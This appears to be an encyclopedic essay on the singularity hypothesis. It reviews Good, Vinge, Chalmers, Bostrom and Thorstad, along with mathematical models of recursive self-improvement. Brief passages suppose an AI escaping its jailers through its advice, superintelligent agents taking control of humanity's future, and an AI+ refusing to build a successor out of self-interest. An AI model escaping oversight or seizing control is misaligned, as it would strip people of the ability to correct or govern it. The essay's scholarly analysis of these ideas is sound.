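# Superintelligence and the singularity: self-improving systems, universal reasoners, and whether intelligence is one quantity

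## What superintelligence, the singularity and recursive self-improvement mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. The singularity hypothesis is that machines able to improve their own intelligence would do so faster and faster, until they became superintelligent and human history changed course. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this since the 1960s. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "singularity" and "self-improvement" to mean different things.

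### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its modern form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good defined this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

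Writers who quote the passage often leave out that last condition. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage but stops just before the condition in *The Singularity*, the paper that did most to bring the subject to academic philosophers. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes it in full and then complains that Good did not pursue the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

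Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition the machine is better at that too. Chalmers spells out the next step. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The definition does not settle how much better each machine would be than the one before, or how long each would take to build. Ever smaller gains at ever longer intervals would fit the definition without producing an intelligence explosion, so the next section examines the premises separately.

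### Where the word "singularity" comes from

Good's passage does not contain the word "singularity". The term goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary *John von Neumann*, which recalls a conversation between the two mathematicians about the accelerating advance of technology. It seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarises the conversation without quotation marks, so it is hard to be sure which of them chose the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

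Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the singularity with superhuman intelligence. He first used the term in a 1983 opinion article, and his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium made it more widely known. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought faster progress without it would only bring a glut of technical riches. He thought such an intellect could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or from biologists improving the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which extrapolates long-run trends in technology to a rupture in human history around 2045.

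Two early forecasts have already failed. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated from hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, a forecast he later disowned.

### Three senses of the word

Chalmers distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means any ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, whatever drives it. Ulam's recollection fits this sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was perhaps also using it in July 2026 when he declared that the world was now in the singularity, while describing the transition as one exponential curve with no single tipping point. His claim is at least arguable if it means that change is fast and bewildering, but it would need quite different evidence if it means that machines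 have far surpassed human intelligence.

In the strict sense of "singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … has infinitely many terms but sums to four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before the four years are up. Chalmers concedes that physics rules this out, since even a limit on available energy would stop it. But by the same reasoning, he thinks, both might still rise to whatever limits physics does set. Growth of this kind is called a finite-time singularity,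 the term always used below for the mathematical sense.

In the moderate sense, which Chalmers calls the core of the idea, a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not hardware also speeds up or anything diverges to infinity. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. From here on, "singularity" has this moderate sense but also requires that the explosion break the continuity of human history. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as alternative names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Separating the two terms is useful because someone might accept that machines could improve very quickly and still doubt that the result would upend everything else.

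### What a singularity hypothesis has to specify

According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a complete singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad credits this scheme to Eden, Moor and colleagues, in the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, but their introduction lists two features, acceleration and discontinuity, and treats the quantity as part of the acceleration.

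Thorstad's version seems the better one, because authors differ most over which quantity they mean. Eden and colleagues found contributors and predecessors measuring computations per second per dollar, the total output of goods and services, and the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. These all have standard units. Thorstad takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents, which Good's argument also needs but which is much harder to measure. A steep curve for the price of computation is evidence about intelligence only with a further claim about how the two are related, and only if a curve can represent intelligence at all. Thorstad grants this last point for the sake of argument and directs his objections at the growth.

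The break in history is the vaguest of the three components, and it contains at least two ideas. The first is about control. On Thorstad's reading, the discontinuity arrives when artificial agents far more intelligent than people are firmly in control of humanity's future. The second is about prediction, and it explains the word "singularity" better than mathematics does. Eden and colleagues trace the metaphor to black holes, where quantities such as density stop being meaningful and an event horizon hides what lies beyond it from outside observers. By analogy, people before the singularity could not foresee or understand what superintelligent minds would do. Either kind of break could happen without the other. A superintelligence might take over in a way that somebody had predicted in detail, or it might stay under human direction and still make the next decade impossible to forecast.

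### How far above human, and in what way

The definition of superintelligence given at the start follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine doesn't qualify, however much better it plays than the world champion, because it excels in only one domain.

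Chalmers instead uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers whom Thorstad quotes, set a different threshold of general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

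These definitions differ in more than the level of ability they require. Bostrom's compares performance domain by domain, so one could in principle check it with a long list of tasks, without combining the results into a single score. Placing a system as far above humans as humans are above mice requires a scale on which to measure that distance, and "a thousand times as much" requires a unit as well. Chalmers explicitly assumes, as a simplification, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and he notes that the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense without comparisons of this kind. Much of the later discussion depends on whether this assumption holds.

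Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The standard example is a detailed software copy of a human brain on fast hardware. At a million times the original speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation, and it does best on work that divides into parallel parts. For example, a million AI programs could share the search for a new drug, each testing a few compounds and posting the results for the others. Such a system improves when it gains members or when someone organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans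 in practice cannot do at all. The nearest example of such a gap is between chimpanzees and people, who have language and long-term planning. A quality superintelligence might grasp the structure of a genome as directly as a person recognises a face.

Speed alone probably can't make up for every lack of quality in thinking. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not, because the dog would only have the same thoughts sooner. Vinge therefore calls fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and suspects that most speculation about superintelligence considers only this weaker kind.

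One objection comes from the theory of computation. A person with enough paper and patience can work through any computer program by hand, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a human could eventually produce all its answers, and the two would differ only in speed. But the person would be following a program someone else supplied, and finding that program was the hard part. The work might also take longer than the age of the universe, which is presumably why the summary of Bostrom includes the words "in practice".

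Speed still matters. Vinge supposes that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would, over some years of its own time, come up with advice that incidentally set it free. Bostrom counts a brain copy running a million times faster than the original as one form of superintelligence, but Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone is no increase in intelligence. For Chalmers, the same copy is not even AI+, unless the brain's owner was already the cleverest person alive and something besides speed also improved.

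### What counts as self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building AI. This excludes many systems that improve themselves, such as a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The program gets better at chess but not at writing chess programs, so the gain does not feed back into the process that produced it.

At least three different processes are called recursive self-improvement. In the most literal one, a program edits its own code. A bad edit can damage the program making the edits, and the gains are limited to what better code can get out of the same machine, but a round of editing might take only seconds.

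Good's ultraintelligent machine instead designs another machine, which may have a different architecture and hardware, while the original may stay unchanged. Calling this "self"-improvement is slightly inaccurate, since each new machine is better than the last but no machine improves itself. It is also slower than self-modification, because somebody or something has to build and test each successor.

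A laboratory can also use AI to speed up its research. People still choose the problems, run some of the experiments and decide what to build, while AI does more and more of the rest. Chalmers describes a simple case in which faster processors lead to faster designers of processors, and mentions that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers. If each new system takes over more of the research than the last, this too is recursive self-improvement, but of the laboratory as a whole.

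Evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the others. If a company's programmers work twice as fast with AI, it does not follow that any program can usefully rewrite itself, and if a program improves its own code by a few percent, it does not follow that it could design a successor. The laboratory's loop is also slowed by its dependence on people, which limits the other two less or not at all. If AI did half the work on a new system instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. For this loop to become the kind of explosion Good described, the part that depends on people has to keep shrinking. Despite his confidence, Vinge wrote that if nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex work of design, hardware progress would level off, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway.

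## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's passage gets from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers split that step into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In outline, with AI, AI+ and AI++ again standing for human-level, greater-than-human and superintelligent machines, the argument is:

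1. Equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension premise: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification premise: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers adds the words "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion.

The premises set generous time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. If extension and amplification each took forty years, both premises would still be true, though few people would call eighty years of progress an explosion. So someone can accept the whole argument without expecting machines to surpass people in a matter of days.

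A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples would be a nuclear war that destroyed the chip industry, an effective ban on AI research, or a general loss of interest in it. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevented a singularity, he would be concluding only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which nobody could deny. An inability to design better machines would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, could be classified either way.

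### Equivalence: copying the brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers's main argument for the equivalence premise starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He then argues that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. He counts an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person as AI.

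Philosophers have attacked each of these steps. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that human thought is not the kind of thing computers do. Chalmers answers that the machine need not be a conventional computer. If the brain exploits quantum processes that no program can reproduce, as Penrose believes, then engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might act intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, which seems fair here because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He cannot entirely dismiss the objection that something nonphysical affects how the brain works and that nobody could copy it, but he sees little evidence for this.

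His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve must live on one of those planets. Its evolution here is therefore poor evidence that it was easy. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers accepts that this objection and the complexity of evolution raise enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. His main support for the premise is therefore emulation. He allows about a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he says these estimates are not science.

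### Extension: can the method be improved?

The argument for the extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Since such a method is improvable by definition, the only open question is whether the first AI will come from one. Chalmers thinks machine learning would qualify, because researchers could refine the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Ordinary human reproduction, which is how people currently create human-level intelligence, does not qualify.

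Brain emulation isn't an extendible method either. Once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it any cleverer. So the method that best supports Chalmers's first premise gives no direct support to his second. He replies that emulations would still help people find an extendible method, for instance by running on fast hardware or by letting researchers experiment with changes to the brain's design. This is plausible, but it adds a step that an AI produced by machine learning would not need. Machine learning has become the main route to more capable AI, so this gap in the argument matters less than it did in 2010.

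The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) raised a more technical objection in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claiming that extendible methods in Chalmers's sense do not exist unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that an exam timetable never puts a student in two rooms at once, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds such a timetable when one exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they and McDermott are right, Chalmers's second premise loses its support.

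Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that McDermott's formal definition demands far too much. It requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in a class that contains the hardest problems in NP, and that size grows with each improvement. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs improve until they vastly outperform humans, who can't solve all those problems quickly either. A program that found a good timetable for a million students in a second would be far better than any human scheduler, even if it sometimes missed the best possible one. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott agreed with this reply.

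McDermott also complained that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that the extension premise needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. On his definitions, this can be as little as the distance between an average person and someone slightly cleverer than the cleverest person alive. To reject the premise, one would have to believe that machine design stops improving somewhere within that range. That could happen if human intelligence were close to the highest possible, or if the limit of what people can design happened to be at the human level. Either is possible, but would be a strange coincidence.

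### Amplification: the proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on the third premise, for which Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, which may be a human or a machine, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on, and each machine must be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ to count as the next in the series. If every machine in the series can create another, the series never ends, and after enough steps it reaches AI++.

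Chalmers suggests at one point that δ can be treated as a ratio. Suppose that each AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before it, and that superintelligence means a hundred times the intelligence of AI₀. The series then reaches superintelligence after 49 generations. As Chalmers notes, his premise need only hold for a limited number of generations, such as a hundred.

Chalmers bases the claim that each machine can produce another gain of 10% on the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, then the best machine it can design is at least 10% better than the best that AI₀ could design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design something at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂.

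If the thesis fails, improvement may continue forever without leading to superintelligence. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine is then more intelligent than its creator, but the total gain over AI₀ is only about 18% after three generations and 21% after ten. It stays at about 21% however many generations follow.

McDermott raised this possibility as a flaw in the logic of the proof. Chalmers correctly replies that he had already excluded it by requiring each machine in the series to exceed its creator by at least δ. In the example, a machine only 5% better than AI₁ doesn't count as AI₂, so the series ends after one step. This keeps the argument valid, but whether the series continues in reality depends on the proportionality thesis, which a definition can't establish. Shrinking gains put a ceiling on the total only if their sum is finite,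 and some series of shrinking gains, such as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, have an infinite sum.

Whether gains in intelligence are proportionate also depends on the scale used to measure them. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale, they score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a base-2 logarithmic version of it, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements well enough for the conclusion to be about superintelligence in the ordinary sense. People can use intuition to rule out some absurd scales, but they can hardly use it to judge whether one machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis depends on differences of that size.

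### The example of Turing

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who he says was better at design than an average person by a relatively small amount, yet designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two criticisms of this example. First, it covers only one moment, while the question is whether gains stay proportionate over many rounds of improvement. A sceptic can accept that they were proportionate, or better, at some moment in the history of computing. Second, Chalmers chose a moment at the very beginning, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

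Thorstad's other criticism is that the example confuses intelligence with skill in design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater design ability. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, so that better designers build machines that are themselves better designers, but the example would no longer fit because Turing's machines could not design anything. It is also unclear whether the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since his designs suggest it was very large.

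Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct evidence, though they do not show that it is false. Turing's case is too far from the question of how well machines slightly better than people at designing machines would design machines themselves.

At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher offered Chalmers a parody of the argument that shows how much depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better probably can't make pupils 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. A machine designer can replace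 the hardware as well as the training, which removes the brain's limit, but there may be others.

Chalmers also falls back on speed in case better algorithms run out. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. He says such a being would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, if not as far as humans are beyond mice. This is a good reason to think the practical consequences of an explosion could arrive even if the proportionality thesis fails. But it doesn't rescue the amplification premise as he originally stated it, because he stipulated in his 2010 paper that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence.

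### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle means that no ability can be used to increase itself in the way the argument requires. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink as in the example above. Chalmers takes shrinking gains most seriously. He finds an upper limit near the human level unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He also considers whether intelligence resembles a landscape with many peaks, where a designer who makes only small improvements gets stuck on a low one. He replies that a designer, unlike evolution, can see a higher slope some distance away and jump to it.

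If there are correlation obstacles, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would be uninteresting. Machines might, for example, keep getting better at programming without improving at science or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this an open question, but he points out that a brilliant programmer who was poor at diplomacy could still write a program that was good at it. Distinguishing between abilities also lets him restate the argument without assuming a single measure of intelligence.

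Chalmers thinks the defeaters, or manifestation obstacles, are the most serious obstacles of all. Some are circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, but he considers motives a more likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not forbid it, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. An AI+ might also refuse to create a more intelligent successor, because it could be intelligent enough to see that doing so was against its interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted a successor might be enough to overcome these obstacles, but only if it came first, since otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

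None of these defeaters would refute the argument, since its conclusion is conditional on their absence. Chalmers's greatest doubt about whether a singularity will happen therefore concerns the defeaters rather than his premises, and someone could accept every premise and still think a singularity unlikely.

Chalmers's 2012 reply answered 26 commentaries. By his count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. One of the three, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argued from the theory of computation that a machine of one computational class can never create a machine of a more powerful class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that the abilities of mice, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class, so a machine far more intelligent than Einstein could belong to it too. The economist Robin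 Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because intelligence is already growing through culture and rising IQ scores. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add some 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but would fall far short of AI++.

Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the space of possible minds. He was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his case might largely depend on it.

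### Bostrom's argument from optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes a different approach and asks how quickly intelligence would grow. As Thorstad presents it, the argument starts from a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion happens if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low for long enough. This is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low.

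Thorstad finds five such reasons in the book. If the first human-level AI is a brain emulation, its makers could quickly simplify it so that it ran faster, or could emulate other people's brains. An AI could learn from a much larger store of knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. It could run on more or better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these three are plausible ways to improve a system, but denies that they would take it anywhere near superintelligence. He notes that humanity as a whole already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom himself concedes that improvements to emulations might soon bring diminishing returns.

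The other two reasons would give stronger support if they were true. One is that existing programs might be a single software insight away from superintelligence. The other is that AI's general reasoning might become good enough for it to work on its own improvement. Thorstad answers that these possibilities merely restate the singularity hypothesis, and that Bostrom gives no evidence for either. This seems fair for the single insight. The point about general reasoning is better than he allows, because researchers can look for AI that does useful work on AI. But it doesn't show that recalcitrance would be low once AI could do that work.

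Bostrom also argues from history. Suppose that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months while people put a constant amount of effort into improving them. A system with twice the capacity then gains twice as much per month for the same effort, so recalcitrance must have halved. If the system then takes over the design work, doubling its intelligence also doubles the optimisation power, so each doubling makes growth four times as fast. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, which is a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, growth would only be exponential, and possibly quite slow.

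Thorstad objects that Bostrom gets the history wrong in two ways. First, research effort increased instead of staying constant. Economists estimate that doubling the capacity of computer chips took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Second, intelligence did not grow in step with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's own formula therefore would not produce even exponential growth.

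Thorstad's point about research effort proves less than he supposes. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed to *double* the number of transistors, but the formula defines recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one *unit*. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, both the total and the number added each year rose more than two-million-fold. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply, and Bostrom's model would still produce a finite-time singularity, though a somewhat later one.

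Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other point. If a million times as many transistors adds only a few units of intelligence, then recalcitrance measured in those units has risen. But this argument requires some idea of what a unit of intelligence is, and neither Thorstad nor Bostrom gives one.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. He thinks supporters must do more than show that very fast growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. Until they provide strong reasons, he says, people should give the hypothesis little credence, even if no one has proved it false.

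According to Chalmers, opponents have to say which obstacle they expect to prevent an explosion, and supporters have to show that there will be no such obstacle. Thorstad meets the opponents' burden by naming structural obstacles and giving reasons to expect them. His demand for extraordinary evidence fits Bostrom's model, in which intelligence becomes infinite within 18 months, but it is less obviously appropriate for Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for each step. A hundredfold rise in intelligence over thirty years requires growth of about 17% a year. Transistor counts grew at more than twice that rate for half a century, though nobody knows whether intelligence can grow like that.

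Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in his 2022 working paper. In the abstract of the published article he calls them "undersupported", although he still says in the article itself that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom show only that the assumptions are undersupported. His case that the hypothesis is probably false depends on his further evidence that research gets harder as it advances and that bottlenecks slow it down.

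A cruder way to put the burden on supporters is to point out that no intelligence explosion has ever happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) emphasizes that sixty years have passed since Good's article without one. Those years count against Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but they are only weak evidence against his argument, which predicts an explosion only after machines become better than people at designing machines. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that the singularity deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely, because so much would be at stake. Thorstad could accept that reason for studying the hypothesis without finding the hypothesis any more likely.

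Philosophers have since begun to answer the sceptics. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has better arguments for it and weaker objections against it, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. This partly changes the subject, since Thorstad criticised the strong version, in which machines become many times more intelligent than people. But they also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Thorstad had asked for this kind of support, so the dispute is now about the evidence rather than who bears the burden of proof.

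*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, accepting that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It maintains only that recursive self-improvement could change AI systems' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. That view is compatible with Thorstad's claim that machines will probably not become a thousand times more intelligent than people.

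## When self-improvement speeds up, levels off or diverges

Growth models put numbers on how much each machine in Chalmers's series improves on the last and how long it takes to build. Most of them start from a single equation, in which A is some measure of AI capability:

increase in A per unit of time = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r describes the feedback. When A rises by 1%, the yearly increase in A rises by about r%. If r is 0, capability has no effect on progress, and A grows by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage of A. If r is 1, the percentage stays the same, so A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and A reaches a finite-time singularity.

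Here are three cases, all with k = 1 and A starting at 1:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

At time 1, halfway to the singularity, the three values are still within a factor of two of each other. Anyone with rough measurements from the first half of the period could easily mistake one curve for another.

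Bostrom's 18-month model has an exponent that approaches 2. In Thorstad's description, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months. This fits an equation in which human designers keep working alongside the machine and at first contribute as much as it does. Most of the growth comes near the end. Intelligence takes about fifteen and a half months to reach ten times its starting level, and less than two and a half more to reach a thousand times. Exponential growth with a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce the same rise.

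The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. People who use these models usually mean that the curve will fit for a while and then stop fitting. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord answers that a model can be useful over a limited range. If capability levels off only after rising many orders of magnitude, an equation that fails at the end may still describe most of the rise.

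### Where the exponent comes from

The equation by itself gives no reason to expect one value of r rather than another. Recent work derives the exponent from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, A is the level of a technology and L is the number of researchers:

increase in A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The parameter λ accounts for duplicated effort, since people working at the same time repeat each other's experiments and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. The parameter β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage falls as the technology advances. Jones takes β to be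 above 0, so a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

AI changes this because software can do the work of researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computation, and let C be the computing power, or compute, that a laboratory devotes to research. If AI systems do all the research, the available labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

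increase in A per unit of time = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this becomes the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and A diverges. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and percentage growth slows.

Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion. The AI systems become more numerous, or do the same work with less computation, but they don't become more intelligent. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because the systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

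Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report on automated AI research, use "r" for the ratio λ/β rather than the exponent, and several later papers follow them. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but their values can differ. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3. Below, r always means the exponent, and "return to research" means the ratio.

### Why the length of each round matters

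In the standard equation, any gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord shows that whether growth can diverge depends on this delay, called the generation time.

Suppose that each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. The continuous equation with r = 2 and k = 1 reaches infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A still grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. A stays finite however much each round adds, so long as the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum.

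Ord's theorem states that growth has a finite-time singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains. If they take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. A then diverges even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, because their sum is still infinite.

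The example of the computer designers who run on their own chips, and whose speed becomes infinite after four years, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Now suppose that no doubling of speed can take less than one month, because a factory needs at least that long to produce new chips. This limit prevents the singularity, but growth is still fast. The doublings finish at months 24, 36, 42, 45, 46.5 and 47.5, so at month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, it is only 64 times its starting level. It then continues to double every month and reaches about 262,000 times the starting level by month 60.

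Solomonoff's assumption that speed doubles each time is stronger than necessary. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the times for successive generations still add up to a finite total if speed rises with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast, the total is infinite.

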